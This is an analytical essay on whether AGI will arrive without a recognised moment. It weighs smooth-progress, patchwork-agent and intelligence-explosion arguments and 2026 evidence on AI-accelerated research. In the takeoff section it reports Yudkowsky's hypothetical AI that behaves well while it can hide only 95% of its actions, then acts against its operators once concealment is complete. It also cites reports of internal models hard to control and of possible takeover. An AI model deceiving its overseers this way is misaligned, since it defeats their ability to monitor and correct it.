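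### The kind of inevitability that survives

The claim that AGI is strictly inevitable depends on a law of history that rivals can never restrain one another, and no such law exists. Nuclear powers and their neighbours have restrained one another for more than fifty years, even though nuclear weapons offered an immediate advantage. Strict inevitability is therefore unproven. But preventing AGI would require every capable country to give up a technology that does not yet exist, has no close substitute, and promises quick riches and military power, and there is no clear case of that happening before.

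A weaker claim, that someone will build AGI eventually, is harder to dismiss. If a worldwide ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. With a 0.5% annual risk, those chances rise to 78% and 61%. Any constant risk leads to failure in the end. Lovely grants this about the very long run, but it gives little support to Barnett and colleagues, who think that a country that refuses AI will quickly fall behind and that bans only delay what is coming. A ban that lasted a century would prevent AGI during the lifetimes of nearly everyone alive today.

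The argument that societies can choose not to build AGI does not refute the weaker claim that AGI, if technically possible, will be built unless societies stop it. Stopping it is difficult because no single company, and probably no single country, can do so just by halting its own work. Yet only a few governments need to agree as long as training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. Better methods and new chip factories will both increase the number of governments needed, so an agreement that two or three could enforce today may need a dozen later.

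## The argument that AGI will arrive without a recognised moment

Several people who build or study AI systems expect AGI to arrive without a recognised moment, meaning a date or event that most informed observers accept as its arrival. Some think progress is too smooth to have a turning point, or that no threshold would matter enough for people to notice it. Others think general ability will belong to a whole network of systems, or that companies will keep it to themselves. An agreement not to build AGI would be harder to enforce if inspectors could not tell when somebody had built it.

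### One smooth curve

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, but an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing unusual when crossing it. Altman expects living through the rise of AI to be similar. He wrote that progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve".

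Exponential growth looks proportionally the same from every year, so no year stands out as the one in which the curve turned upward. Suppose that ability, on some scale, doubles every year and now stands at 100. Five years ago it was about 3, which seems negligible, and in five years it will be 3,200, which seems unimaginable. When it reaches 3,200, people will look back on 100 as negligible and ahead to 102,400 as unimaginable.

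Six months later, Altman suggested that AGI might already have arrived. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025), he proposed that people agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. He described a "fuzzy period" in which a growing number of people think AGI exists. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he had predicted in 2024 that AGI would come within five years and have surprisingly little effect on society. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later spoke of an "AGI era", which also suggests a period rather than a date.

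Altman blamed the confusion on the lack of a definition, saying "we never defined that", although OpenAI's 2018 charter did define AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, told Patel in October 2025 that he had always kept to the definition used in OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person or better. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AGI by that standard was at least a decade away. Within about two months, one founder of OpenAI suggested that AGI had already arrived and another put it in the mid-2030s or later. Both expect smooth progress, but they disagree about the date because they mean different things by AGI. A sudden jump in ability would not necessarily have settled that.

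Karpathy bases his own argument for a gradual arrival on the economy. He told Patel that he had looked for computers and mobile phones in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and could not find them. Such inventions improve and spread so slowly that their effects blend into existing growth of about 2% a year. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store and few of the features people now associate with it. He expects AI's effects to blend in the same way. In a call centre, AI might take 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, each of whom supervises five AI systems, so there would be no particular day on which machines replaced the staff.

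A large economic effect could go unnoticed if it is spread over many years. A technology that raises a country's output by 10% over 20 years would add only about half a percentage point to growth each year. Growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

But a technology can have a date even if it doesn't show up in GDP. Nobody disputes that the iPhone went on sale in June 2007, even though economists can't find it in the statistics. Karpathy's evidence is about effects, so it supports the claim that AGI's effects will lag behind its abilities, but not the claim that people will be unable to say when those abilities appeared.

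Patel objected that AGI, unlike computers or phones, would be labour itself, equivalent to billions of extra workers who could invent products and start companies. He pointed out that growth has sped up before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, which cut an economy's doubling time from about 350 years to 35. At 20% a year, which Patel thinks AGI could bring, an economy doubles in less than four years. Hong Kong and Shenzhen have already managed decades of growth above 10%. Karpathy doubted the records from before the Industrial Revolution and replied that computers had also replaced labour, since people used to do calculations for a living.

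Patel probably has the stronger argument, because Karpathy's examples are all technologies that still needed people to do most of the work. But Patel does not expect a recognised moment either. He said that someone who looked closely at 1770 or 1870 would find no key invention that changed everything. Historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, though they agree that it happened. The arrival of AGI could be just as hard to date, even if its effect on the economy were just as obvious.

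The best reply to the smooth-curve argument is that people can measure gradual change and agree on a threshold. The world's population grows smoothly, but the United Nations named 15 November 2022 as the day it reached eight billion. Demographers knew that the true date could easily have been months away. People accepted the date as a convention because they agreed on what to count and what total to mark. If researchers agreed that AGI meant matching the median skilled adult on 90% of a published list of tasks, they could announce the week in which a system passed, even if progress had been smooth.

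This reply assumes that the tests keep working. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic admits that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities. Developers can write harder tests, but they must then work out how the new scores relate to the old ones, and people may disagree about that too. Still, the limits of the available tests don't count against the idea that progress is smooth. Altman's curve supports the claim that AGI will arrive unnoticed in the sense that there will be no sudden jump, and statisticians can test whether the curve is smooth.

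### No line worth crossing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think an agreed definition of AGI would not help much. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) responds to a dispute over OpenAI's model o3, which some commentators had called AGI. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called it a "jagged" AGI, meaning that it was excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Narayanan and Kapoor think sceptics miss the point when they give their usual reply that nobody agrees on a definition. They suggest that if AGI were such a momentous achievement, it should be obvious when someone has built it.

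Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI. AI affects the economy only when people adopt it, so companies first have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

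Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that every kind of definition of AGI fails. Some definitions refer to a system's internal workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which nobody knows how to observe directly. Others refer to its behaviour on tests, but developers can build systems that pass the tests without being very useful. OpenAI's definition refers to effects, namely whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor find this kind the most useful, but they say it describes the state of the world and not the system. For instance, medical research may require large experiments on people. If society never allows AI to run them, AI can't outperform medical researchers, however capable it is. They conclude that people can judge only in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

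The medical example is hard to reconcile with the discussion of risk in the same essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. An AI that could run a clinical trial but isn't allowed to has the capability but lacks the power. Under a definition like Morris and colleagues', which doesn't require deployment, it could still be AGI, just as a surgeon who loses a licence still knows how to operate. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that a laboratory can't reproduce all the complications of real work, so nobody will know whether the system has the capability until people try it. That is a reason to expect uncertainty about when AGI arrives, but it doesn't show that there is no date.

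A technology can have a recognised moment of arrival even if its effects are slow. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Hardly anyone noticed, and ordinary people didn't travel by air until decades later, but historians treat that day as the start of powered flight because the difference between flying and not flying is fairly clear. Slow adoption therefore isn't enough to show that AGI will have no such day, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on the lack of a clear threshold.

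The law also affects whether an announcement of AGI would matter. If Congress passed the bill that Sanders and Casar proposed, a company that declared it had built AGI would in effect be confessing to a crime. Investors, rival governments and the company's own staff might also react to the declaration, whatever the system could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about sudden effects if AI systems could rapidly improve their successors, since this might cause some discontinuities even with slow adoption. They want governments to watch for such self-improvement, but point out that definitions of AGI don't measure it. A system might match people at most tasks without being able to speed up AI research very much, or the reverse.

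Their case is strongest for the idea that AGI could go unnoticed because its effects lag behind its abilities. They also predict that AI will become useful in different occupations at very different times, which gives some support to the idea that people will never agree on what counts as AGI. A programmer and a nurse could look at the same model and honestly disagree about whether it had reached human level.

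### Tasks that stop counting once machines do them

People also expect more of machines as the machines improve. Altman writes that people quickly go from being amazed that AI can write a good paragraph to asking when it will write a novel, and from being amazed that it can make a medical diagnosis to asking when it will find a cure. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes, meaning that they become the least anyone expects. Researchers call a stronger version of this habit the "AI effect", in which a machine learns to do a task and people then decide that the task never required intelligence.

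The stronger version could hide any amount of progress. Suppose people list 100 tasks that require intelligence, and machines learn ten of them every year. Machines can do 50 of the original tasks after five years and all 100 after ten. But if people cross off each task as soon as a machine can do it, machines score zero on the remaining list every year until no tasks are left.

People are sometimes right to stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence. Before 1997, many thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue then beat him but could do nothing else, which fits Chollet's warning against inferring general intelligence from a machine's skill at chess. Critics had learned that a narrow machine could win at chess, so they had good reason to drop it as a test. They would not have had that reason if Deep Blue had also been able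 to write a sonnet and correct a tax return.

People can also make the definition of AGI easier to meet. Karpathy told Patel that most discussions of AGI now leave out physical work, which he considers a major concession. He guesses that work someone could do from home makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy. Altman relaxed the definition further when he proposed treating AGI as already past, because Karpathy's definition was still far from met. Altman then set a much harder test for superintelligence, which would have to outperform any person, even one using AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. By July 2026 he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

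These shifts in both directions support the claim that AGI could arrive unnoticed, in the sense that people have no agreed definition of it. Writing the criteria down in advance is a good defence, because it makes later changes visible and obliges whoever proposes them to give a reason. The AI effect is also different from ordinary impatience. Someone who wants an AI to write a better novel may still be willing to admit that it is AGI.

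### General ability spread across many agents

All of this assumes that AGI will be a single system. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before large language models were widely known. He starts from services that AI companies already sold, such as translation and speech recognition. Translation may require extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but a translation service has a limited task, and it stops once it has translated the text it was given.

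Drexler then argues that if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will also automate the work of developing AI. The result would be a collection of services that can produce new services. Suppose a hospital wants a system for scheduling operations and nobody sells one. One service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others would suggest designs, build the system and test it, and another would monitor it in use and upgrade it. The finished scheduler and the testing service could each do only one task, but together the services could eventually meet almost any request.

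Drexler named this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. The idea fits Chollet's definition surprisingly well, because both treat general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills. In CAIS, though, the whole development process would have that ability, rather than any of its products.

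Developers now often adapt one general model to many specialised jobs, a somewhat different path from the one Drexler described. That makes general ability easier to notice than his account suggests, since an examiner can test the underlying model.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents, which can use tools and carry out a series of steps. It proposes that general ability may first appear as a patchwork AGI, formed by agents with complementary skills. The paper's reasoning is mainly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and it becomes profitable to build software that sends each job to a suitable agent. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in the economy instead of a particular machine.

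They illustrate this with a report on a company's finances that no single agent can write:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work and asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market news to analyse trends.
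5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The network can produce a financial analysis that none of its members could produce alone, but it can also fail in ways that a single capable agent would not. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the report, the network succeeds about 77% of the time. Financial analysis is also just one skill, and the members of a patchwork AGI would have to cooperate like this across most of the things people can do.

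For that to happen, agents from different companies must be able to work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. Connecting 50 agents to 200 tools could take as many as 10,000 separate connectors, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces that to 250, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

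The cost of adoption matters in the same way. New general-purpose technologies often lower measured productivity at first, because companies pay to reorganise before they see any benefit. If replacing human work with agents stays expensive, few agents will be connected to one another and the network will have few abilities. The network could grow very quickly if standards reduce that cost to almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that adoption happens after AI becomes capable. In a patchwork, AI becomes capable partly through adoption, so the lag they describe would delay AGI itself as well as its effects.

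Tomašev and colleagues write that a patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival". Developers can run a standard set of tests on a single model before they release it, but nobody releases a patchwork. Its agents belong to different owners, who add, remove and update them all the time, and nobody is responsible for testing the whole. Testing every possible team is not feasible, because 100 agents can form nearly four million different teams of four.

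Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for signs of general ability in the network instead. The main sign would be that agents routinely solve problems together that none of them can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks the best teams complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents exchange work and look for stable groups that communicate heavily and act as "intelligence cores". Since the change may be continuous, the group would measure how fast the network's abilities are growing as well as whether they have passed a threshold.

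These are sensible things to measure, but doing so would require records of what agents do, which competing companies hold and have little reason to share. Human involvement also makes it harder to decide whether a network counts as AGI. A network might hire human experts for narrow tasks while it sets the goals and coordinates the work. The group would still count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. If the people did more than that, the claim that the network is an AGI would become trivial, because any network that includes people can do what people do.

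A patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and three agents can each do a different 30, so together they can do 90. If the orchestrator sends only 70% of tasks to the right agent, the network completes 63% of all tasks. A new orchestrator that chooses correctly 95% of the time would immediately raise this to about 86%, even though none of the agents had improved. Tomašev and colleagues say such a sudden change is possible, and that people might introduce the new orchestrator or it might emerge from an automated process. In that case, AGI would have an arrival date, which an engineer could probably find in the records afterwards.

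The most serious objection is that a network of specialists may never become general. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. While writing the post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share one. Different tasks also draw on many of the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system. Combining specialists to handle a new problem is also difficult, and seems to require an overseer with a broad understanding of the world.

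That last point threatens the claim about recognition as well as the claim about generality. If the overseer has to understand every kind of problem well enough to divide it up and judge the results, the overseer may be an AGI, and an examiner can test it. Tomašev and colleagues answer that a network may not need a central orchestrator, because agents could borrow or buy skills from one another as people do in a market. They also compare networks of agents to companies, which do things no employee could do alone. But every employee is generally intelligent, so companies don't show that narrow members can form a general whole. The brain is a better example, since none of its regions is generally intelligent by itself. But its regions developed together over a very long time, whereas a patchwork would have to connect agents that different companies built for different purposes.

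Ngo did find it plausible, as Drexler argued, that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But single models have become much more general since 2019, and even since Tomašev and colleagues wrote. A network could still become an AGI before any single model does, particularly if it combines several leading models. But the more each member can do alone, the shorter the period in which only the network is an AGI. The patchwork AGI hypothesis therefore supports the claim that AGI could arrive unnoticed because general ability is spread over many systems, but only for that period.

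### Models the public cannot use

Even a single system that was plainly AGI could go unnoticed by people without access to it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees want to keep future leading models for internal use only, and there is also debate about whether to train new ones at all.

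If a company kept its best model in-house, it could still sell products based on it for science or office work. Outsiders would see some of the model's output but could not choose their own tests. They might know that it had solved a famous problem but not whether it could manage a small shop.

So far, the companies have not kept their models entirely secret. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release. Anthropic said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-6 Astra was also public by then. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted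 testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public knew about Astra for several weeks before most people could try it.

Outsiders can also learn about unreleased models from their results. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anyone with enough training can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. This works well for mathematics, where the answer is public and verifiable, but much less well for judgement or learning on the job. Mills says the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but that describes superintelligence, so whether any of them already counts as AGI remains open.

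An obvious objection is that if people inside a company knew they had built AGI, its arrival would not have gone unnoticed. The first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The authorities told local newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up, and the public learned the truth three weeks later, after Hiroshima. The bomb still had a clear moment of arrival. Secrecy supports only the claim that the public would find out late, and the delay may be short when more than two dozen people are willing to talk to a reporter.

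Insiders with access to the model may still not recognise AGI, though. They disagree about definitions as much as everyone else, and Anthropic's tests had stopped detecting improvements in models that its own staff used every day. Unlike the physicists who could see the explosion in the desert, engineers who use a slightly better model every few weeks may find it as hard as Altman suggests to tell which week AGI arrived.

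Holding models back could make AGI's arrival more noticeable to the public. Suppose a company's staff watch its models improve by two points a month on a test, from 50 to 98 over two years, while the public still has the version that scored 50. If the company then releases its latest model, the public will see a 48-point jump in one day and may well remember the date, even though the staff saw only small steps.

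## The argument that AGI will come as a sudden threshold

A company that holds back its models could make AGI look sudden to the public, but some researchers expect a jump that would surprise even the company's own staff. Their main reason is that AI can learn to do AI research. Once AI does this well, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and AI might go from below human ability to far above it within months.

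### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought somebody would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

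Good's machine is far more capable than AGI. A machine that only matched typical people would be no better at designing AI than they are, so AGI might exist for years without setting off an intelligence explosion. The explosion could also come first. A system that was superb at AI research but poor at law or teaching would not be AGI, yet it might start an explosion that produced successors better than humans at everything else within weeks. AGI would then arrive much more suddenly than if it came before the explosion.

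### How smooth progress could have abrupt results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that every invention has precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing, starting from *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it fell just short of doing so.

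The arithmetic of chain reactions explains why "almost" made such a difference. If each atom that splits causes an average of 0.99 others to split, a single split leads to about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. If the average is about 2% higher, at 1.01, a single split leads to about 21,000 in the thousandth generation, and the number keeps growing.

AI could have a similar effect when it no longer needs people for some step. Suppose a research project takes 1,000 hours of human work, and AI can do part of that work almost instantly. If AI does 90% of it, people still work 100 hours, so the project goes ten times faster. At 95% it goes 20 times faster, and at 99% 100 times faster. Each additional percentage point speeds the project up more than the one before, and at 100% people no longer limit the pace.

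Yudkowsky's own examples are about obstacles outside the laboratory. In one, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little, because approval takes most of the time. It would have a large effect only once it could get round the bureaucracy. In another, an AI wants to act against its operators' wishes. While it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would behave well to avoid being caught, and it would act once it could hide everything. A small improvement in concealment would therefore change its behaviour completely, after its earlier good behaviour had reassured everyone.

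His main example is human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. He infers that a fairly small change to a mind's design can make it vastly more general.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

Christiano expected a slightly worse AI to exist before any extremely powerful one. People would put the weaker AI to work, so the economy would change dramatically before the powerful one arrived. Specifically, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. If he was right, the world would have years of unprecedented growth as a warning.

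Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in a sudden threshold, predicted that economic growth would stay near its usual rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy before then. He also expected AGI to come from a dedicated project rather than as a side effect of other work, because he thought it would be easier to build on purpose than by accident. He expected the first AGI to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale.

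Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build reactors, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and will exploit every intermediate step. Yudkowsky replied that what evolution produced is still evidence about which designs are possible. If a modest change made apes far more general, researchers might find a similar change in AI, whatever they were aiming at. This shows that such a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence that one is likely. The first modern humans also had roughly our brains, and much of the human advantage came from the knowledge that language let people accumulate over thousands of generations.

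Events since 2021 partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Companies have sold a long series of AI systems, each somewhat better than the last, as Christiano expected. But world output is growing much more slowly than 19% a year, even though AI can now prove famous theorems, and that fits Yudkowsky's prediction better.

They also found one question to bet on. In 2022 Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky won, but he had given the result only about twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by about two to one. The lead-up to the result fit Christiano's expectation of gradual progress, because a Google DeepMind system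 had missed gold by one point the year before.

Christiano now expects much faster progress than his essay might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, there would hardly be time for output to double over four years first. A slightly worse system could still precede each powerful one, but only by weeks, and the economy would have no time to respond.

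### The feedback arithmetic

Good's argument implies that each machine could design a better one, but it doesn't imply that each design would take less time than the last, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

Suppose the software ability of AI, meaning how much useful work it can do with a fixed number of chips, takes six months to double. Let r be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The total time in months is then

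6 + 6r + 6r² + 6r³ + …

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total time is less than 6/(1 − r) months, however many doublings there are. With r = 0.8, they take 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and all of them fit within 30 months. With r = 1.25, they take 6, 7.5, 9.4 months and so on, and growth slows down.

| Ratio (r) | Time to 5 doublings (32 times the ability) | Time to 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | Time to endless doublings |
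|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 months | 27 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 60 months | Never completed |
| 1.25 | 49 months | Nearly 17 years | Never completed |

Nothing real can double endlessly. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls growth of this kind hyperbolic, because its rate rises as the quantity grows. It notes that in finite systems, friction usually slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point friction would slow AI research. Although the sum to 30 months therefore doesn't predict unlimited intelligence, it shows that a thousandfold improvement could come in little more than two years, with the last five of the ten doublings taking less than seven months.

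The ratio r depends on how much each doubling of AI's ability speeds up research and how much more research the next doubling needs. The next doubling may need more because the easiest ideas have already been found. If research effort rises by a factor of 1.5 and the next doubling needs 1.2 times as much research, r is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. If the two numbers are swapped, r is 1.25. Fairly small differences in either quantity determine whether growth explodes or slows.

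Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Some of the gain can be lost at each stage.

An estimate by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, illustrates the loss in the first stage. If researchers at Anthropic used to spend half their time coding and now produced eight times as much code, a standard economic formula implies that their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, because the other half of their work has not become faster. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the true gain is smaller.

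In the second stage, the main obstacle is the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a thousand automated researchers sharing one cluster would spend much of their time waiting for it. If experiments take up 40% of a project's time and can't go any faster, unlimited labour makes the project at most 2.5 times faster. Davidson also considers that some of the best methods may work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover them without more chips.

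The final stage depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio r may change as research goes on. An explosion could begin with r at 0.8 and then slow down as researchers use up the improvements their chips allow them to test.

### The evidence of late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures on how much of the company's research its agents now do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

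Doubling the success rate can make delegation worthwhile. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the task anyway. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes slightly more than three hours on average, so it wastes time. At 46%, it takes about 2.4 hours, which saves a fifth of the time. Smooth progress in reliability can therefore make people suddenly start delegating, which is a mild version of the effect Yudkowsky describes.

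The figures have a serious weakness because researchers choose what to delegate. If they have learned which tasks agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. Success rates also vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If every project needs both kinds of work, the lower success rate limits how much time agents can save.

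People also still supply much of the judgement. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement, and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI similarly found that models could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one. But the OpenAI researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

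METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence on the feedback loop. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

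This assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts a few days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AIs alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would far exceed most definitions of AGI.

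Lifland and colleagues start from METR's figures. If progress has doubled in speed and AI is responsible for 80% of the change, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast in the group had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

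- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations with a speed-up of 1.7. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

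The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on the same few months of data from one company. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.3. The group's assessments have also changed a lot in a short time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published the year before. The November update estimates that AI is now speeding up research as much as the scenario projected for five months later. Both can be true, since they measure different things, but one more report could change the forecast again.

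Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes two further objections. First, METR studied only AI research. An AI that excels at it might still need data from other fields, such as law or medicine, to outperform experts there, and faster AI research would not supply that data. Second, more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that is separate from the computing power used for experiments. If extra chips for experiments are responsible, the acceleration came partly from spending and is weaker evidence of feedback.

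Even a real doubling in speed would not by itself be an explosion. If doublings of ability used to take six months and now take three, growth is faster, but r is still 1 unless the next doublings are shorter still. Davidson therefore treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The findings count against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but they don't test the view he finds more plausible, that computing power will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. He thinks "it could still go either way", which seems about right.

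An earlier survey also suggests that automated research would not guarantee a large acceleration. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and experienced forecasters considered a world in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration in that world at 20.5%, and the median forecaster put it at 18%. They answered in August 2025, though, and may well give higher numbers now.

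### Why there may be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that an intelligence explosion would not come with an unmistakable warning. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. People try to look calm while checking how others react, so everyone in a room can conclude that nothing is wrong.

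Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke may be better evidence of a fire, but it doesn't have that effect. He argues that no result in AI would work like an alarm, because after each one respectable people could still say that AGI is decades away.

People cannot count on experts to see an invention coming, either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Fermi thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky once attended a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far away. He then asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them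 gave tentative answers.

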